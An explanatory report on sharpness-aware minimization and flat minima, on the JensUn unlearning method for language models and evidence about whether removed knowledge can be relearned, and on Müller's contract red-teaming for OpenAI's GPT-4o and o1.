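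In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) give stronger evidence that SAM does something besides flattening minima. They studied two-layer networks on a task simple enough for proofs. Each input is a list of 1s and −1s, and the correct answer is the product of the first two.

For a plain network without bias terms (learned constants added to its internal signals), they proved that with enough training data, all of the flattest solutions generalize. When the first layer has bias terms, one of the flattest solutions memorizes the training examples and fails on every other input. SAM also failed to generalize in their experiments with this network. With a simplified normalization layer, some of the flattest solutions again fail, but SAM found one that generalizes. Flatness cannot explain this result, because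 the solutions that generalize and the ones that fail are equally flat.

It is unclear what causes the better accuracy. Müller and colleagues found that full SAM and SAM-ON both slightly lowered the rank of a network's features, roughly the number of independent directions they use, from about 4,000 to between 3,700 and 3,800. Nobody has shown that this change improves accuracy.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

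Newer experiments have also found that SAM can improve accuracy without leading to flatter minima. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) compared matched training runs with the same initial weights and data order. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, SAM raised accuracy from 72.0% to 79.4% while sharpness increased on all three of their measures. On the larger TinyImageNet, SAM improved accuracy but slightly reduced sharpness, so its accuracy gains do not always come with sharper minima.

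They think sharpness partly reflects how finely a network has to separate its classes. In a small experiment, they moved two rings of points closer together. The networks still classified every test point correctly, but their minima became sharper.

Mason-Williams and colleagues' ResNet results have a weakness, though, because the formulas they use do not include logit normalization. Without it, an unregularized network that fits its training data perfectly can look flat just because its class scores are large.

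*Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) found that sharpness did not reliably predict generalization in GPT-2 language models. With the common optimizer AdamW, sharper models tended to have smaller gaps between training and test loss. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) found that flatter minima, including those found by SAM, did tend to generalize better when the training data stayed the same. More training data also improved generalization, but apparently in a different way.

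The most direct challenge to the 2023 correlations is that adaptive sharpness may be the wrong measure for transformers. In a transformer's attention mechanism, two weight matrices affect the output only through their product, so multiplying one by any invertible matrix and compensating in the other leaves the output unchanged. Adaptive sharpness corrects for rescaling individual weights but not for this much larger set of equivalent settings. Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (*Hide & Seek*, 2025) treat each set of equivalent settings as a single point and measure sharpness along curved paths between those points. They found a strong correlation with generalization in image and language transformers, and showed that adaptive sharpness is only a first approximation to their measure.

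This is a good reason to doubt that the 2023 study settled the question for transformers. However, a strong correlation supports the flat-minima hypothesis only if the flatter models generalize better, and the objection does not explain the mixed results for ResNets. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) develops the same idea mathematically and derives generalization guarantees under assumptions about the data and the network's behaviour near the training examples. Another new measure, in *Rényi Sharpness* (2025), correlated strongly with generalization, but it was tested on image sets smaller than ImageNet.

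Researchers still disagree about why SAM works. *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) attributes the success of several SAM variants to a preference for flat minima, which it derives from the stability of their updates. Perturbing only part of a network does not necessarily reduce flatness. In *Layer-wise Adaptive Gradient Norm Penalizing Method for Efficient and Accurate Deep Learning* (2025), perturbing between two and four important layers improved accuracy and left the gradient even smaller than perturbing every layer did. SAM-ON's extra sharpness may therefore be specific to normalization layers, although a small gradient is only a rough sign of flatness. *Gradient-Energy Guided Block-Wise Perturbations for Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) cites the finding about normalization layers as a reason to treat parts of a network differently, and divides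 SAM's perturbation among blocks according to their sensitivity.

A distinction made by Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* helps reconcile much of this. Penalizing a quantity during training can be useful even if it does not predict which of many finished models generalizes best. SAM can therefore be a good training method even though sharpness predicts generalization poorly.

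They also argue that sharpness predicts generalization much better when combined with a measure of complexity. They look at pairs of models in which one is both flatter and less complex, and count how often that model still has the larger gap between test and training loss. For ResNet-18s without normalization layers, with the size of the weights as the measure of complexity, this happened in 49.5% of pairs when they measured sharpness for tiny changes to the weights, but in only 3.4% when the changes were about half the size of each weight.

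These results are more encouraging than those of 2023, but the test is easier. It leaves out every pair in which the flatter model is more complex, and it predicts the gap in loss, whereas Andriushchenko and colleagues mainly predicted test error. Complexity may also account for much of the result. When Cheng and colleagues measured complexity by the overall size of a network's class scores, the same ResNets had few contradictions even with sharpness for tiny changes. For WideResNets without normalization layers, even the best combination was wrong in 27.7% of pairs.

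## Language models: unlearning and red teaming for OpenAI

In *Unlearning That Lasts* (September 2025), Singh, Müller and colleagues introduced a method called JensUn for removing knowledge from language models, and a stricter test of whether the knowledge is gone. The results below come from a revised version, which added a fifth author, Amit Peleg, also at Tübingen.

Language models learn private data and dangerous information from their training text. Training a new model without the unwanted text would solve this, but it costs far too much. Unlearning fine-tunes the existing model instead. The developer puts the facts to remove into a forget set and related facts to keep into a retain set. It is hard to remove the facts in the forget set without damaging those in the retain set or the model's general abilities.

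### From gradient ascent to JensUn

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. If the correct token has probability p, the usual training loss is −ln p. The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by raising this loss on the forget set.

But −ln p has no upper limit. It is 2.3 when p is 0.1 and 13.8 when p is one in a million. By then the model has long stopped giving the answer, yet training can keep raising the loss by changing weights that the model needs for everything else. When Singh and colleagues tried gradient ascent, the model got every question wrong in both the forget set and the retain set.

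JensUn gives the training an end point. For each question in the forget set, the target is the phrase "No idea", repeated and cut to the length of the original answer. Training reduces the distance between the model's output and this target, which JensUn measures with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q it is

JSD(P ‖ Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = ½(P + Q).

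KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P ‖ M) = Σ P ln(P/M), summed over all tokens.

If there are only two tokens, the model's output is (0.9, 0.1) and the target is (0, 1), then M is (0.45, 0.55), the two KL terms are about 0.45 and 0.60, and the divergence is about 0.53. The divergence can never exceed ln 2, about 0.69, because M is always at least half of P and half of Q, so neither ratio inside the logarithms can be larger than 2.

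On the retain set, JensUn minimizes the same divergence between the new model's output and the original model's, so it preserves the original answers, including wrong ones.

One could also train towards "No idea" with the KL divergence alone, which reaches zero once the model gives the target with certainty. The important difference is at the start of training. Let q be the probability that the model gives to the target token. The gradients with respect to the token scores then have the sizes

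- KL: 2(1 − q)
- Jensen–Shannon: q(1 − q) ln((1 + q)/q)

The original model rarely answers "No idea", so q starts out very small. At q = 0.001, the KL gradient is about 2.0 and the Jensen–Shannon gradient about 0.007. The retain gradient is zero at this point because the model is still identical to the original, so it can't counteract the forget gradient. In the experiments, KL training damaged the model's general answers early on, and they never recovered. With JensUn, the forget and retain gradients stayed similar in size and answer quality stayed steady.

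This balance may be less reliable than it looks. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) report that the forget gradient dominates early in training. Their successor method, JensUn++, also uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but rescales the forget gradient at each step to compensate.

### A stricter test of forgetting

As with NINCO, part of the contribution is to correct how other researchers measure success. Some existing tests use invented authors, so the model must first learn the facts it will then forget. Many of their questions also have yes-or-no answers, which a model can guess correctly half the time.

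Singh and colleagues built a dataset called Lesser-Known Facts (Less Prominent Facts in the revised version). It has 100 forget questions about five historical subjects: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, the fishing disputes known as the Cod Wars, the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa and the Battle of Talas. The answers are specifics such as names, dates and the number of seconds Challenger flew before breaking apart (73). The model should still be able to answer another 500 questions on related subjects, such as Apollo 11. Of these, 400 are for training and 100, about different events, are for testing.

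Most earlier tests scored answers with ROUGE, which counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer. This can give a wrong answer a higher score than a correct one. If the reference is "The capital of France is Paris", the answer "Paris is the capital of France" scores 0.5 and "The capital of France is Marseille" scores 0.83. Singh and colleagues instead had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge whether each answer was correct. Six people reviewed 360 of its judgments and agreed with nearly all.

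They also asked each question in many ways. A fact counts as forgotten only if the model fails on all 15 paraphrases, both when each is asked alone and when it follows three solved questions from the retain set, which encourage the model to answer. In one comparison, this raised the measured accuracy on the forget set by up to 43 percentage points over asking each question once. The strict test makes sense because someone who wants private data removed will not be satisfied if rewording a question brings it back.

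The main experiment used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. Apart from gradient ascent, the methods in the table are:

- GradDiff, which adds ordinary training on the retain set to gradient ascent
- NPO, which replaces gradient ascent with a gentler penalty on the original answers
- RMU, which disrupts the model's internal signals on text from the forget set
- KL, which uses the KL divergence where JensUn uses Jensen–Shannon

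| Method | Forget-set accuracy | Retain-set accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.0% | 60.1% | 0.50 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | 2.0% | 46.8% | 0.22 |
| NPO | 6.0% | 44.8% | 0.27 |
| RMU | 12.0% | 59.1% | 0.37 |
| KL | 1.0% | 51.3% | 0.36 |
| JensUn | 0.0% | 56.0% | 0.48 |

For the win rate, a judge compares the new model's answers to general requests with the original model's, and 0.5 means equal quality. RMU kept slightly more of the related knowledge, but only JensUn removed all the targeted facts while keeping answers to general requests about as good as before.

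JensUn did less well on RWKU, an existing test in which the model has to forget famous people. When Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini had to forget ten people, its accuracy on direct questions about them fell from 78.6% to 6.1%, but its accuracy on related questions it should still have answered also fell, from 60.8% to 42.4%. With twenty people and the same settings, it still answered 16.9% of the direct questions correctly. Removing everything about a person is harder than removing twenty facts about an event, and closer to what a privacy request would require.

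### Does the knowledge come back?

Unlearned models often recover lost answers when fine-tuned on unrelated data, which suggests that they still contained the knowledge and had only stopped expressing it. This is also a practical problem, because companies routinely fine-tune models after release.

Singh and colleagues fine-tuned their unlearned models on either 200 general-knowledge questions unrelated to the dataset or the 400 training questions from the retain set. The table shows forget-set accuracy for models with 400 steps of unlearning, twice the usual number.

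| Method | After unlearning | After unrelated questions | After retain questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| KL | 2% | 43% | 51% |
| RMU | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| JensUn | 1% | 3% | 3% |

The longer training matters a great deal. With the usual 200 steps, JensUn's accuracy still stayed at 3% after the unrelated questions, but it rose back to 23% after the retain questions, about the same as for RMU.

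They also tried a method that combines NPO with sharpness-aware minimization, the technique Müller had studied in 2023. It is meant to keep the model in a flat region, where small changes to the weights should not undo the unlearning. On this dataset, accuracy rose from 15% after unlearning to 58% after relearning. But they searched only a few settings and could not get the method to work well even before relearning.

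The paper's title describes JensUn's forgetting as "almost irreversible". Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) give reasons for caution about that claim in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, presented at ICML 2026. They tested ten common unlearning methods, but not JensUn, and found that lasting removal without wider damage was "exceptionally challenging".

In one experiment they used gradient ascent to remove scientific abstracts and computer code from the language model Yi-6B, in 100 successive requests. Accuracy fell from 78.9% to 9.1% on the removed texts and from 65.5% to 6.2% on the retain set. A brief fine-tuning on the removed texts brought the figures back to 80.0% and 65.0%. When they unlearned with a learning rate six times as high, both accuracies stayed at around 2% after the same fine-tuning, so the removal lasted, but the damage to the retain set did too.

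Fine-tuning on the removed texts teaches them to the model again, so recovery in this test does not prove that the model had kept them. But in Xu and colleagues' main experiments, a tenth of the texts was enough to restore performance, which is hard to explain if the rest had really been removed. They found one possible exception, a method that changes only the most influential weights. It lowered accuracy on the removed texts to 27.8%, and fine-tuning on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5%. But the model also lost 14 points on the retain set.

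*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found a similar pattern in eleven unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, which were meant to lose hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking. Two versions whose general behaviour was intact regained 27 and 30 points of accuracy after relearning. Versions whose general behaviour had changed heavily regained little, because they had already collapsed.

Singh and colleagues have some good evidence that JensUn is an exception to this pattern. They fine-tuned a JensUn model on the forgotten facts about two of the five subjects, then asked about the other three. After 1,000 steps it answered 9 of 60 questions. In a test on the Salem trials alone, fine-tuning on ten of the twenty facts recovered only one of the other ten. Testing on facts left out of the fine-tuning separates recovery from new learning much better than retraining on everything. Storing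 the weights at lower precision, which can also revive lost answers, recovered nothing. But none of these models had more than 8 billion parameters, and short facts may be easier to remove than long passages of text.

Later tests by Peleg and colleagues, from the same group and including Singh and Hein but not Müller, are less favourable to JensUn. Besides asking for facts about a named event, as earlier tests did, they asked which event a fact belongs to and posed indirect questions that never name the event. After training on data modelled on Lesser-Known Facts, the model unlearned with JensUn still revealed 12% of the facts about the Challenger disaster in at least one form. RMU did far worse. The model unlearned with it had seemed to forget nearly everything when asked the old type of question, but revealed 100% of the facts when asked the new ones.

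JensUn also removed too much knowledge. The original model answered 44% of questions about the shuttle Challenger that were unrelated to the disaster, such as the year of its first flight, but after unlearning it answered none. The old retain set had no questions this close to the forgotten subject, so the model wasn't trained to keep that knowledge. With better training data, JensUn removed all the targeted Challenger facts and kept more of the other knowledge.

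After Peleg and colleagues used JensUn to remove four subjects one after another from Llama and a small Mistral model, over 70% of each model's answers to forget-set questions were gibberish, often just "No" repeated many times. This weakens one of the original arguments for JensUn, that a fixed target would prevent random output. JensUn++ trains the model to refuse in a complete sentence, even when it has already begun the old answer, and produced no gibberish in the same test.

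Relearning was also more successful than in the original paper. Peleg and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the retain set until they answered over 90% of it correctly. With JensUn, 18% of the forgotten facts then came back on Llama, 20% on Qwen3.5-9B and 45% on the Mistral model. With JensUn++, the figures were 11%, 12% and 23%. The wider range of questions may explain some of the increase from the earlier 3%, but 45% is too high to call the unlearning "almost irreversible". Peleg and colleagues had an interest in showing that their new method beats the old one, and no outside group seems to have published a test of JensUn yet.

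### Red teaming for OpenAI

According to his CV, Müller does contract work for OpenAI as part of its Red Teaming Network, a group of outside specialists who help test its models by deliberately looking for harmful or unwanted behaviour. He describes the role there as safety research on language models and vision-language models, which also process images, and lists GPT-4 and GPT-4o among the models he tested.

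OpenAI's system cards, which report on the safety testing of its models, partly confirm this. The cards for GPT-4o (August 2024) and o1 (December 2024) list his name among the outside testers. His CV does not mention o1, but it gives only examples, so the omission is no reason to doubt the listing.

OpenAI recruited more than 100 outside testers for GPT-4o, which can hold spoken conversations as well as process text and images. The testers spoke 45 languages between them and worked in four phases, starting with unfinished versions of the model and ending with candidates for release. Testing in stages let OpenAI fix problems and have people check the fixes before the model's public release.

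The system cards do not attribute findings to individual testers, so we cannot tell what Müller found or whether OpenAI changed anything because of it. Taking part also does not mean he endorses OpenAI's plans for its models.
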